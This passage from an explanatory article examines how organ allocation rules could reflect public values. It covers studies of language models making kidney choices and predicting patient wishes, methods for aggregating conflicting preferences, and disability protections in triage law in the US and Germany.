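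Accuracy also doesn't show whether people would want their answers turned into a rule. A model trained on forced choices could predict nearly every answer about the patients with three and four drinks a week and still produce a policy that most participants rejected when they had the chance. For P4, more data of the same kind might eventually show which model is right, but it would be quicker to ask P4 whether a second child should make a difference.

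## Language models as stand-ins for stakeholders

Returning to people with follow-up questions takes time and money, which makes language models an appealing substitute. These models, the software behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, learn from large amounts of text, including much of what people have written about medicine and fairness. A model could stand in for a person in three ways: as a decider, choosing which patient gets a kidney; as a predictor, estimating what treatment an incapacitated patient would have wanted; or as a simulated respondent, answering a survey in place of a member of the public. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others, because a model could predict most patients' wishes about resuscitation and still misjudge how the public would rank strangers for a kidney.

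### Models as deciders

Dickerson and colleagues gave nine models the same kidney choices that people had faced in earlier surveys. *Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used real records from the American waiting list. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, August 2026) tested models on dilemmas about treating rare diseases, and *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, August 2026) tested them on cases of patients whose own behaviour may have made them ill.

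| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Dickerson and colleagues | GPT-4o; Claude 3.5 Haiku; Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro; Gemma 3 27B; DeepSeek V3 and R1; Llama 3.3 70B |
| Murray and colleagues | GPT-4o; Claude 3.5 Sonnet; Gemini 2.0 Pro |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o, 4.1 and 5; GPT-OSS-20B; Claude 4 Sonnet; Gemini 2.5 Flash; Gemma 3 27B; DeepSeek V3; Llama 3.3 70B; Qwen3 14B; Mistral Small 3.2 |
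| Hosseini and colleagues | GPT-5.5 and 5.4 mini; GPT-OSS-120B; Claude Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5; Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite; Gemma 4 31B; DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash; Llama 4 Scout; Llama 3.3 70B |

Newer models have superseded everything in the first two rows and most of the third. The last row is the most current, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek have released newer models since.

The kidney study reached a wide audience in September 2026, when Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026) reported that chatbots make "less nuanced decisions than human doctors". The article appears to be about the work of Dickerson and colleagues, which Penn State University had publicised five days earlier. However, the people in the comparison did not take part as doctors. The university describes them as research participants and does not specify any medical training.

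In the first kidney test, each model went through the same 14 choices 60 times, choosing between patients who differed in age, daily drinks and number of dependants. When only one attribute differed, the models mostly agreed with people about age and drinking, but several disagreed about dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the patient with fewer dependants. GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models favoured the patient with more, but their choices differed from people's when age or drinking also varied.

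The second test used the eight patient profiles from the kidney exchange study by Freedman and colleagues. Every model agreed with people about the top two profiles and the bottom two, and two versions of Gemini reproduced the whole human order. Many of the others put drinking ahead of age. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' age or health. They would choose a 70-year-old light drinker who has had cancer over a healthy 30-year-old heavy drinker, although the scores estimated from people's choices imply that about 80% of people would pick the 30-year-old. The DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. These models behaved as if they ranked the attributes in a strict order and never traded one off against another.

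Dickerson and colleagues also used pairs from the study of unstable preferences by Boerstler and colleagues. The models matched people on the easy pairs, but on contested ones most models often disagreed with the majority of people. This is less serious than it sounds, because one of the contested pairs in the original study split people 53 to 47, so even a model that always sided with the majority would contradict 47% of their answers. The more informative finding is that models gave more weight to years of life gained and working hours after the transplant, while people gave more to waiting time and obesity.

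The models also varied much less than people did. Across the 14 choices, people picked the less popular patient of the pair in 17.3% of their answers. The models did so in between 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and 0.24% (Llama 3.3, or about 2 answers in 840). When offered a coin flip, the models hardly ever chose it, while people in the original survey chose it for 30% of their answers. Replacing the coin flip with "I need more information" or a statement that both patients deserved the kidney made little difference.

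### What a few thousand human answers can fix

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of examples so that its output resembles them. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models on 3,960 choices, 30 from each of 132 people, and tested them on each person's ten remaining choices. For comparison, they trained a small neural network and a decision tree on the same data.

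| Share of people's answers predicted | Forced choice: before | after | With coin flip: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |
| Neural network | – | 77% | – | 67% |
| Decision tree | – | 78% | – | 64% |

Before fine-tuning, the models did little better than guessing on the forced choices. Fine-tuning improved them a lot, but the best of them only matched a decision tree trained only on these answers. So once the researchers had a few thousand real answers, whatever the language models had learned about human values from the rest of their training gave no measurable advantage here.

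The fine-tuned models started to use the coin flip, but often on the wrong questions. More than 60% of their flips fell on questions where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the flips people made. If people flipped on about 30% of questions, as in the earlier survey, a model flipping at random would misplace 70% of its flips. The models may have learned roughly how often people choose the coin flip without learning much about which questions lead them to choose it.

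### Newer models that mostly draw lots

The August 2026 study of blame found nearly the opposite behaviour. In its main scenario, two patients need the same kidney. Patient B used to smoke, drink heavily or take drugs, which may have contributed to the kidney failure. B has since stopped and has the same prospects after a transplant as patient A, who had no such habit. In an earlier survey of people facing this choice, 67.6% gave the kidney to A, 3.2% to B, and the rest wanted to decide at random. Hosseini and colleagues found that the models chose to decide at random in 82.6% of trials.

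In a related scenario, the models rated B about as responsible for the habit as people did, with averages of 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. But they rated a decision based on B's behaviour as much more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 against 3.9. Seven of the 12 models could run with or without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out extended working before it answers. Models in reasoning mode chose A even less often than the others, in 9.4% of trials against 24.7%. In their written reasoning, they usually stated that B was responsible and then gave equal treatment as a reason to disregard this.

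Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier coin-flip result to the scenario, in which the patients differ only in blame. They found that calling the random option "flip a coin" made no difference. The scenario explanation is plausible because in the earlier pairs a model could treat heavier drinking as a sign of a worse outcome. The models they tested are also newer, which may explain some of the difference.

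The exceptions did not match people either. Llama 4 Scout chose A almost every time and never at random. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human pattern but gave the kidney to B in about 20% of trials. Models also responded strongly to whether B could have known about the health risk, a factor that hardly affected people's answers.

These models' answers can be defensible and still poorly reflect what the public thinks. As Hosseini and colleagues note, there is no consensus that blame should affect allocation at all. But the German public gave considerable weight to whether patients had caused their own organ failure, and a committee that consulted these models instead would probably have concluded that it hardly mattered.

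### Rare diseases and real waiting lists

Zhao and colleagues gave 11 models 208 cases, each with two defensible actions that served different ethical principles. All the models favoured justice over the patient's own benefit, autonomy or protection from harm, choosing it in 57% to 70% of the cases where it was an option. These choices most often served what the study calls equal distribution of resources, ahead of priority for the neediest. Some of them may reflect concern about cost, because the study defines equality in terms of whether a very expensive therapy takes up too much of a limited budget.

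The models' choices depended much more on who had to decide than on which model was answering. On a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, the type of decision-maker scored 0.50 and the model 0.07. In an analysis of the GPT models, the odds of choosing the option that respected autonomy were 5.7 times higher when an individual had to decide than when a committee did. However, Zhao and colleagues compared different cases instead of changing the decision-maker within the same case. Dilemmas about budgets tend to go to committees, so the type of dilemma may explain some of the difference. The study also has no human comparison, so it can't show whether people would have answered differently.

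The waiting-list study compared models with the make-up of the list rather than with human choices. Murray and colleagues first asked three models whether candidates were medically compatible with a kidney, using blood type, height and weight. Even with the criteria spelled out, the models were only 80% to 88% accurate, whereas a few lines of code would apply the same criteria without error.

The models then picked one of 15 compatible candidates for each of 20 kidneys. When the records left out blood type, height and weight, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose women more often than their share of the candidates, and Gemini 2.0 Pro chose men more often. With the full records, all three models' choices were closer to proportional. Proportionality is a questionable test of fairness, because candidates also differ in things that ought to count, such as years of waiting. The rankings also changed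 when a model was given the same candidates again, most of all with GPT-4o, which is a more practical concern for a match run.

An organ network seems to have little to gain from letting a language model allocate organs. Its current software applies a published formula, and a committee that dislikes one of the weights can change it. A language model has no such formula, so someone would have to infer from its choices, as with a survey respondent, how much weight it gives each factor.

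### Predicting one patient's wishes

Predicting what an incapacitated patient would want is a more promising use, partly because relatives predict this correctly only about 68% of the time. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea of a patient preference predictor to 2007 and the formal proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. They wanted to survey large numbers of people about hypothetical treatments and relate the answers to characteristics such as age, education and religion. The predictor would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient was likely to want.

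Some philosophers objected that predicting a patient's preferences from other people's values fails to respect the patient, even if the prediction is right. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing a personalised version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They describe a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A language model fine-tuned on her own words might indicate that she would, even if most women like her would not.

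The training data could include the patient's emails, blog and social media posts, health records, transcripts of conversations with doctors, and purchasing and browsing histories. Answers she gave to questionnaires or discrete choice experiments about treatment while she was well would be better still. Developers could give the medical material more influence by repeating it more often during training. The predictor would estimate which treatment she would choose, how sure she would be, and how much say she would want her family to have.

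In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply to critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) argue that a patient preference predictor no more accurate than a relative would still help patients who have no one to speak for them, and might ease the distress of people who have to speak for a patient. They want the predictor to inform the people making the decision, not replace them.

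Critics have raised many objections, some of which have fairly good answers. Privacy is a serious problem, but patients could consent in advance to each type of data, and a hospital could run the model on its own computers. Social media posts show a curated self, but people also present themselves favourably when they discuss end-of-life care with a doctor. Better advance directives would be simpler, but decades of promoting them have had limited success. The worry that a family will feel unable to dispute a numerical prediction is harder to dismiss. Earp and colleagues would let families decline to see the prediction, but this helps only if they decline before learning it.

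*Patient preference predictors revisited*, an article on intensive care for brain injuries, adds that such models ignore factors such as the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships. Wishes also change, so a model may predict what someone wanted years ago. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* points out that human surrogates face the same limitation.

The objection with the most awkward consequences concerns whether the predictor should predict what a patient would choose or what fits their deeper values. Suppose a patient would refuse an intravenous drug out of a morbid fear of needles, even though the drug fits everything else they value. Earp and colleagues think the predictor should recommend the drug because it should target the patient's deeper values. But the established test compares a predictor's output with what competent people say they would choose, so it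 would count that recommendation as a mistake.

Two of the proposal's critics, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, helped build the first working prototype. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One version used only demographic data, a second used data likely to be in health records, and a third added personal preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners, and the best reached 70.6%. The comparison with partners is the more useful result, since how good 70.6% is depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation. The prototype covered a single decision and did not use a language model. In April 2026 Earp and colleagues wrote that they had not yet completed or formally tested their own version, which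 would use one.

Earp and colleagues are encouraged by a project that interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a language-model simulation of each person. The simulations reproduced people's answers to a general social survey about 85% as well as the people themselves did two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy on medical questions would be much better than most human surrogates achieve. But the 85% is measured relative to how often people repeat their own answers. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a simulation that does 85% as well gets 68% right, the same as the relatives.

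Even a perfect predictor of this kind would not produce an allocation weight, because it covers only patients' wishes about their own care.

### Simulated respondents

Simulated respondents are attractive because a model doesn't get tired after 15 choices, so it could work through every pair of patients a designer can think of. It could also answer in the role of people who are hard to recruit, such as patients too ill for a long survey. If its answers matched theirs, a network could update its allocation weights every year at almost no cost.

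The first obstacle is that simulated answers lack diversity. Suppose 57% of the public would choose patient A, and a model chooses A 99% of the time. A thousand simulated answers would put support for A at 99%, give or take 0.6 percentage points. The large sample makes the estimate precise but no more accurate, because it amounts to asking one respondent a thousand times. Hosseini and colleagues avoid this mistake in their statistics by treating each model configuration, rather than each answer, as one observation. Adding more models may not help much. The 11 models in the rare-disease study came from seven developers, but the principles chosen were almost the same whichever model was answering.

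A composite allocation score needs a number for how much a difference in health should count against a difference in age. A survey of language models that always pick the younger patient cannot supply that number, because no difference in health changes their choice. Models that were merely more decisive than people could still preserve the relative weights people give to these attributes.

Designers might instead tell the model whom to imitate, for example an elderly dialysis patient from an ethnic minority. Dickerson and colleagues cite research in which small changes in wording substantially altered the answers, even from models trained to mimic human judgements. Designers can also check the imitation only by asking the people concerned. In the British kidney survey, ethnic minority patients gave a close tissue match much less weight than white patients did. A simulation that drifted towards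 the majority view would have missed this difference. Designers are most tempted to simulate the groups for which they have the least data to test the simulation.

A standard correction can't fix how often the models are indecisive either. The older models flipped the coin far too rarely, while the newer ones, in a different scenario, chose at random nearly three times as often as people did. A designer would need human answers to the same questions to know which way to adjust, and a decision tree given those answers would do about as well.

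Consent is a separate problem that more accurate simulations would not solve. Committees consult the public partly to give a rule legitimacy, but nobody takes part in a simulated survey, so nobody can refuse to answer, object to the question or later complain that the committee ignored them. Simulations built from interviews come closer to real participation, because a real person agreed to talk. But a person who agreed to a two-hour interview about their life did not agree to having a simulation's answers counted as their vote on who gets a kidney, and they might have changed their mind after hearing the case for the other patient.

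Simulated answers seem most useful before a survey starts. A designer could test draft questions on several models to find wording that reverses the answer, or comparisons in which a single attribute decides it. Removing those questions would save real respondents' patience for the rest. The designer would not use the simulated answers to set the algorithm's weights.

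## Combining people who disagree and excluding some preferences

A composite allocation score uses one set of weights, however many people answer the survey, so somebody has to choose an aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many people's preferences into one set of weights or one ranking. That choice can decide who gets an organ even when every respondent is careful and honest. Stanford's *Whose?*, a textbook chapter on learning from preferences, lists aggregation among the technical choices that embed judgements about whose preferences matter. A committee may also exclude some preferences from the score, even popular ones.

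### One hundred people and three patients

Suppose 60 people give urgency a weight of 0.8 and benefit a weight of 0.2, while 40 others reverse those weights. Three patients need the same organ. Patient A scores 1 on urgency and 0 on benefit, B scores 0 on urgency and 1 on benefit, and C scores 0.55 on both.

| Weights (urgency / benefit) | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 60 people (0.8 / 0.2) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
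| The 40 people (0.2 / 0.8) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Headcount mean (0.56 / 0.44) | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Equal group weights (0.5 / 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The headcount mean averages the weights over everyone, so urgency gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. Because the score is a weighted sum, each patient's score is the average of the scores the 100 people would have given. A gets the organ, but if just two of the 60 switched to the other group's weights, the urgency weight would drop to 0.548 and C would get it.

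Equal group weighting means averaging the answers within each group and then averaging the groups. A committee might do this when recruitment was uneven, as in the British kidney survey, where patients far outnumbered carers. In the 100-person example, this method puts C first, although everyone would rather give the organ to someone else. The result makes some sense because C is everyone's second choice and does fairly well by both standards, while A and B each do very badly by one. But each of the 40 now has one and a half times as much influence as each of the 60.

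The result also depends on how the committee divides people into groups. Suppose the 40 are 20 doctors and 20 nurses, and the committee treats the two professions as separate groups. The urgency weight becomes (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 = 0.4, and B ranks first with 0.60 to C's 0.55. Any of the three patients can therefore rank first with the same 100 answers.

Voting over rankings discards the weights and keeps only each person's ranking of the patients. The 60 rank them A, C, B and the 40 rank them B, C, A. A wins a simple vote by 60 to 40 and would beat B or C head to head. In a Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second, A gets 120, C gets 100 and B gets 80.

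Rankings don't show how good a compromise is. If C rated 0.45 on both attributes instead of 0.55, everyone's rankings and the vote totals would stay the same, but equal group weights would put C last instead of first. With three or more attributes, majority preferences can also form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which never happens with averaged weights. A match run also has to rank patients whom nobody has voted on, so a committee that preferred voting would have to vote on sample patients or whole policies and then look for weights that fit the results.

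When a survey collects ratios, as the analytic hierarchy process does, the ordinary mean can favour different criteria depending on which way the question is asked. Suppose 60 people say urgency is 4 times as important as benefit, and 40 say it is a quarter as important. The mean is 2.5 in favour of urgency. If the survey had asked how much more important benefit is than urgency, the mean would be 1.75 in favour of benefit. With the geometric mean, urgency is about 1.32 times as important whichever way the question is asked, which gives urgency a weight of 0.57.

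### Answering to win

The discussion so far assumes that everyone answers honestly, but Anagnostides and colleagues argue that people with a stake in organ allocation have good reason not to. A small rural hospital gains if organs travel further, so its staff gain by playing down the importance of distance, while staff at an urban hospital gain by playing it up. Patients and their families can improve their chances by overstating the importance of whichever attributes they would score well on. Hospitals can also lobby over which attributes are used, for example by pressing for one-year instead of five-year survival if that makes their results look better.

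This is an argument about incentives, and Anagnostides and colleagues don't measure how often people act on them. They mention a tentative survey that gave "prior living donor" status a weight of 13.9%. They reason that this status should apparently get no weight when the pool of patients is fixed, so respondents must have considered something besides medical urgency. They also accept that the weight could encourage living donation. The figure is poor evidence of self-interest, since few people have donated an organ and a sincere belief in reciprocity would explain it just as well.

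To show that the problem is general, Anagnostides and colleagues cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. It applies to rules that take a ranking from each voter and pick a single winner without using chance. If at least three options can win and voters may hold any ranking, then either one particular voter's favourite among those options always wins or, in at least one situation, a voter can get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking. The theorem doesn't establish how common such situations are, or whether voters would recognise one.

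The theorem applies directly if a committee ranks three or more ready-made sets of weights and chooses one by vote. Averaged weights are a different case because people report numbers, and it may be fair to assume that everyone wants the final weight to be as close as possible to their own. If that assumption holds and there are only two attributes, taking the median weight avoids the manipulation the theorem describes without letting one person decide the result. Someone who wants 0.2 when the median is 0.8 gains nothing by answering 0, because the median stays at 0.8.

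With three or more attributes, the median weights may not add up to 1. If three people each give 0.8 to a different attribute and 0.1 to the other two, the median for every attribute is 0.1, and the medians add up to only 0.3. Rescaling them to add up to 1 can again give people a reason to misreport their weights.

The mean has no such protection. In the example, if just six of the 40 claim that urgency deserves a weight of 0 instead of 0.2, the average falls to 0.548 and C gets the organ, which all six prefer to A getting it. If the 60 respond by claiming that urgency deserves 1, and the rest of the 40 claim 0, the average becomes 0.6 and A gets the organ again. The committee then knows how many people are on each side, but not how they would trade urgency against benefit.

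Dishonest answers are most dangerous when somebody can organise the respondents. In a survey of 10,000 people, one respondent who answers 0 instead of 0.2 changes the mean by only 0.00002, so a single person gains little by lying. A hospital network or patients' association that can mobilise hundreds of respondents has more to gain. Anagnostides and colleagues recommend drawing on mechanism design, the study of rules that take people's incentives into account. A simpler precaution would be to compare the weights that rural and urban hospitals give to distance. The committee could then see which weights depend most on who took part, although a gap wouldn't prove dishonesty, because people who treat different patients may sincerely disagree.

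### When the outvoted are the patients

An honest majority can also leave a minority with very little say. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines a method proposed in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu and colleagues, 2017). The method estimates each person's weights from their choices about whom a self-driving car should spare, then averages the weights. The data included 18 million choices made by 1.3 million people.

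Feffer and colleagues simplify this to two groups, with everyone in a group holding the same weights. They treat each group's weights as an arrow, so the angle between two arrows measures how much the groups disagree. Averaging produces a third arrow between them. If the differences between options are spread evenly in all directions, then

minority's share of disputes won = angle between average and majority / angle between minority and majority

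When the two groups' arrows are at right angles, a minority of 40% wins 37% of disputes and a minority of 20% wins 16%. When the arrows are 150 degrees apart, the shares fall to about 26% and 6%. So a minority wins less than its proportional share, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. If both groups answer strategically, the majority can always choose an answer that cancels out the minority's. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the contest settles into a stable state, the majority wins every dispute.

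The problem is milder with weights for organs. As long as people agree on which direction counts in a patient's favour, nobody gives an attribute a negative weight, so the arrows representing two people's weights can't be more than 90 degrees apart. In the example with 60 and 40 people, the angle is 62 degrees and the 40 win 39% of disputes. If both sides exaggerate as far as the scale allows, the 40 still win 32%.

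Even a proportional share may do little for a minority whose own access is at stake. In the British kidney survey, white patients valued each percentage point of kidney survival from a better tissue match at 1.5 years of waiting, while ethnic minority patients valued it at 0.2 years. Minority patients made up 8% of the sample, so a simple average is 1.4 years. Raising them to 20%, their true share, would lower the average only to 1.24 years, still six times their own valuation. Weighting the two groups equally would give 0.85 years. Better recruitment is worthwhile, but it would barely change a rule that minority patients have reason to think works against them.

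The median would serve them worse because, as Feffer and colleagues point out, when there are two groups the larger one wins every dispute, even if everyone is honest. They also consider random dictatorship, which picks one respondent at random and uses that person's preferences. This removes any reason to lie and gives each group its proportional share. An organ network could pick a new respondent for every match run. A would then have a 60% chance of the organ, B a 40% chance, and C no chance.

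Earlier writers rejected random dictatorship because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. In transplantation, it could also reverse the ranking of the same two patients from one day to the next, and the only explanation a doctor could give the losing patient would be the draw. Some people accept lotteries for scarce treatment, but usually to choose between patients with equal claims, whereas random dictatorship would use a lottery to decide what makes a claim strong.

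Feffer and colleagues conclude that better voting rules alone won't reconcile conflicting values, and that people also need ways to debate those values. Excluding some questions from the vote is another way to protect a minority.

### Seattle's committee and Oregon's list

The Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in 1962 with far fewer places than there were people dying of kidney failure. Doctors first screened candidates for medical suitability. An anonymous committee of seven, including a minister, a lawyer, a banker, a housewife and a labour leader, then chose among those who remained. The committee had no agreed principles, and it considered candidates' marital status, dependants, income, education, occupation and future prospects.

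Shana Alexander described their deliberations in *Life* magazine that November. Critics objected that the members were favouring people like themselves, and in 1968 David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier wrote in a law review that the Pacific Northwest was no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys. Congress largely removed the dilemma in 1972 by extending Medicare, the federal insurance programme, to almost everyone with permanent kidney failure.

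Surveys still find support for favouring patients who have dependants or are valuable to others, so the Seattle committee's choices cannot all be attributed to its seven members being unusual. A weight estimated from thousands of answers would treat candidates more consistently than the committee did, but it would leave an unmarried, unemployed patient no better off. It would also be harder to criticise, because no identifiable person would have made the judgement.

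Oregon's plan went wrong in a different way. In 1989 the state decided to extend Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to more residents by paying for fewer treatments. A commission ranked pairs of conditions and treatments by priority, and the state would pay for as many as its budget allowed, starting from the top. On the 1991 list, that meant the first 587 of 709 pairs. The commission had held community meetings and surveyed about 1,000 residents by telephone, asking them to rate how bad it would be to live with various symptoms and limitations.

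In August 1992 the federal government rejected the plan, saying it conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act. Officials objected particularly to the survey, in which people had rated life with a disability, often without any experience of it. Low ratings reduced the apparent benefit of treatments that would save people's lives but leave them disabled. Ranking people by QALYs creates the same problem. Oregon removed the survey ratings, and the federal government approved a revised plan in March 1993.

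The refusal protected disabled people from other people's guesses about their lives, but without some measure of quality of life, it is hard to explain why a treatment that restores someone's ability to walk should rank above one that does little for them. The objection to quality-of-life ratings is much stronger when they are used to decide whose life to save than when they are used to compare treatments for the same patient.

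### Disability and the last ventilator

In March 2020, disability organisations complained to the civil rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services about several states' plans for rationing ventilators. A 2010 Alabama document listed severe intellectual disability among the conditions that might make someone a poor candidate for a ventilator. Alabama agreed in April to stop using the document, and Utah agreed in August to stop considering patients' long-term life expectancy. The office negotiated these changes, so no court ruled on how far the law required them.

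Utah's change deals with the harder problem, which is that deleting the word "disability" from a plan doesn't help much if another attribute also lowers disabled patients' priority. For example, a score might give a weight of 0.8 to the chance of surviving the current illness and 0.2 to remaining life expectancy, rated as years divided by 40. If one patient would expect to live another 30 years after surviving the illness, and another, who has a disability, would expect to live 15, the difference in life expectancy is worth 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.375) = 0.075 points. The disabled patient then gets the ventilator only if their chance of surviving the illness is more than about 9 percentage points higher.

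Germany's Federal Constitutional Court addressed this problem in *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021). Nine people had complained that the state was doing nothing to protect them if intensive care ran short, and the court ruled in favor of eight of them. Doctors were then relying on legally non-binding recommendations from their professional associations. The court held that the constitution's ban on disadvantaging disabled people required the legislature to act, but it gave the legislature wide discretion over how.

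The court accepted the prospect of surviving the acute illness as a criterion because it involves no judgement about what a life is worth. It did not accept long-term survival, because people whose disability shortens their life expectancy, or whose doctors wrongly assume that it does, would regularly come last. The judges were also wary of frailty scales, since a scale designed for other purposes can count a disabled person's need for help with daily tasks as frailty. Respect for human dignity allowed the legislature to set criteria as long as they did not weigh one life against another.

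Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), the section allowed doctors to consider only a patient's current and short-term chance of survival, not disability, age or frailty. Two experienced doctors normally had to agree on each decision. It also prohibited taking intensive care away from one patient to give it to another. Most participants in the Maryland forums had been willing to allow this in some circumstances.

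Doctors then challenged the law as a violation of their professional freedom, and in an order published on November 4, 2025 the court declared section 5c void. It found that section 5c restricted doctors' freedom to practise their profession, which only a valid law could justify, and that the federal parliament had no power to pass this one because the matter belongs to the German states. The court did not rule on the criteria themselves. Two of the eight judges dissented. The duty to protect disabled people, established in the 2021 ruling, still stands, as the Library of Congress notes, and the states could pass rules similar to section 5c.

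Bremen's professional body for doctors, the Ärztekammer Bremen, welcomed the Federal Constitutional Court's triage decision in *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025). Two days later, the federal and state disability commissioners called on the states to agree on uniform protection in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025). *Schutzpflicht mit 16 Adressaten* (2025), a commentary on Verfassungsblog, complained that the court had told the federal legislature it had breached its duty, then told it four years later that it was not the legislature responsible.

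In June 2026, Germany's state health ministers agreed, with no votes against, that a law is needed to protect disabled patients and give doctors legal certainty. They also decided to commission a legal opinion on whether the states can pass it or a federal law is necessary (Gesundheitsministerkonferenz, *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift*, 2026).

Disability organisations want that law to go further than the court did. In April 2026 an alliance of them, the Deutscher Behindertenrat, proposed in its *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts (BVerfG)* to exclude long-term survival, age and any assessment of quality of life as criteria. Its most far-reaching proposal is that when patients all have a real chance of surviving with intensive care, doctors should not be allowed to compare those chances. If one patient had an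 80% chance and another 30%, the choice would have to be made some other way, presumably by lottery or order of arrival. That would remove one way for prejudice to affect the decision, but if such cases were common, more people would die, some of them disabled. The alliance also wants at least as large a role in drafting the law as medical associations have.

### Who decides which preferences count

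These legal limits conflict with what many people say they want. The German public, for example, favoured giving organs to younger patients, while section 5c ruled out age as a criterion for intensive care. If Germany had derived its triage rules from public preferences, it might well have produced a rule that its constitution doesn't allow.

In the 1970s, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a general argument for filtering preferences. He distinguished personal preferences, about what people get themselves, from external preferences, about what others get. Counting external preferences fails to treat people as equals, because those whom others despise receive less for being despised. This explains why a network should ignore a majority that wants patients of one race to wait longer. Taken literally, though, the argument would rule out the whole survey, because nearly every preference about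 how to rank strangers for a kidney is external, including the wish to help the sickest first. A usable filter has to depend on the reason behind a preference, which choices between patients don't reveal.

Mistaken beliefs are another reason to exclude some preferences. Someone may give low priority to disabled patients because they think such patients are miserable, and change their mind on learning otherwise. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends the view that a person's welfare depends on satisfying their informed preferences. One objection he answers is that nobody can feasibly reconstruct those preferences. He is writing about individual welfare rather than how to rank patients, but the same difficulty arises here. An analyst who adjusts a weight to match what respondents would have said if they knew more is guessing. Giving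 respondents the facts and asking again is more respectful and easier to check.

The main objection to filtering is that it lets experts overrule the public. If a committee asks people what they value and then deletes the answers it dislikes, it had little reason to ask. The risk is real because experts tend to present their own value judgements as something else. The British kidney survey, for example, left out compliance and "self-inflicted" illness on medical advice, although pilot respondents cared about both. Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, cites Paul Samuelson's view from 1947 that society, not the economist, should specify what counts as welfare. On this view, an analyst should work out the consequences of value judgements "whether or not they are shared by the theorist".

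The reply is weaker against a court or parliament than against a panel of advisers. Judges publish their reasons, and voters can replace legislators. A constitutional right is also a public decision, made through representatives, about what later majorities may not do. A working group's decision to drop an attribute before the survey starts lacks that public backing. Samuelson's principle also doesn't settle which answer to follow when a society's constitution conflicts with a survey. The constitution should normally take precedence, because people adopt it knowing that it will constrain them, while survey respondents seldom know that following their answers might break the law.

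Rogowski and John (2024), in *Preferences as fairness judgments*, consider what role preference surveys should have in decisions about social justice, specifically about which treatments a health system should cover. They review the usual justifications for relying on the population's preferences and the criticisms of each, then propose an alternative based on constitutional economics, which studies how people choose the rules they will live under. For organs, that approach suggests asking people which ranking rule they could accept without knowing whether they will ever need a transplant, or what their age, health and income will be if they do. Respondents can't really forget who they are, so their answers will still partly reflect self-interest, but they will at least be judging a rule that would bind everyone, including themselves.

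The same approach lets the public do some of the filtering. Freedman and colleagues asked people which attributes a kidney policy should ignore, and a British survey included the same question about ventilators. If most people want to exclude an attribute, a committee could treat it differently from one that merely gets a low weight. It still couldn't leave exclusions entirely to a majority, because the majority could then outvote minorities, which the exclusions are supposed to prevent.

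Removing an attribute also means deciding where its weight should go. Suppose a survey gives urgency 0.40, survival 0.35 and social role 0.25, and the law rules out social role. Scaling up the other two gives 0.53 and 0.47, which assumes that respondents would have divided the lost weight in proportion. Some may have chosen nurses and parents mainly because they pictured younger patients, who would live longer, and so might want more of the weight to go to survival. If the network runs a new survey that leaves social role out, respondents may infer it from age. It would do better to tell them that the patients have the same social role, and then to publish the old and new weights, along with the number of past offers that would have gone to someone else under the new ones.

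## From community weights to United States organ allocation scores

Lungs are the only organ for which the United States has gone from a survey about values to a composite allocation score that ranks real patients. Committees for kidneys, pancreases, livers and hearts ran similar surveys, but a pause in 2025 stopped their work before any scores came into use. Even for lungs, the survey was only one influence on the score's weights. In November 2025 the board of the OPTN, the national transplant network, changed those weights against the unanimous advice of its Lung Committee.

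### From classes to points

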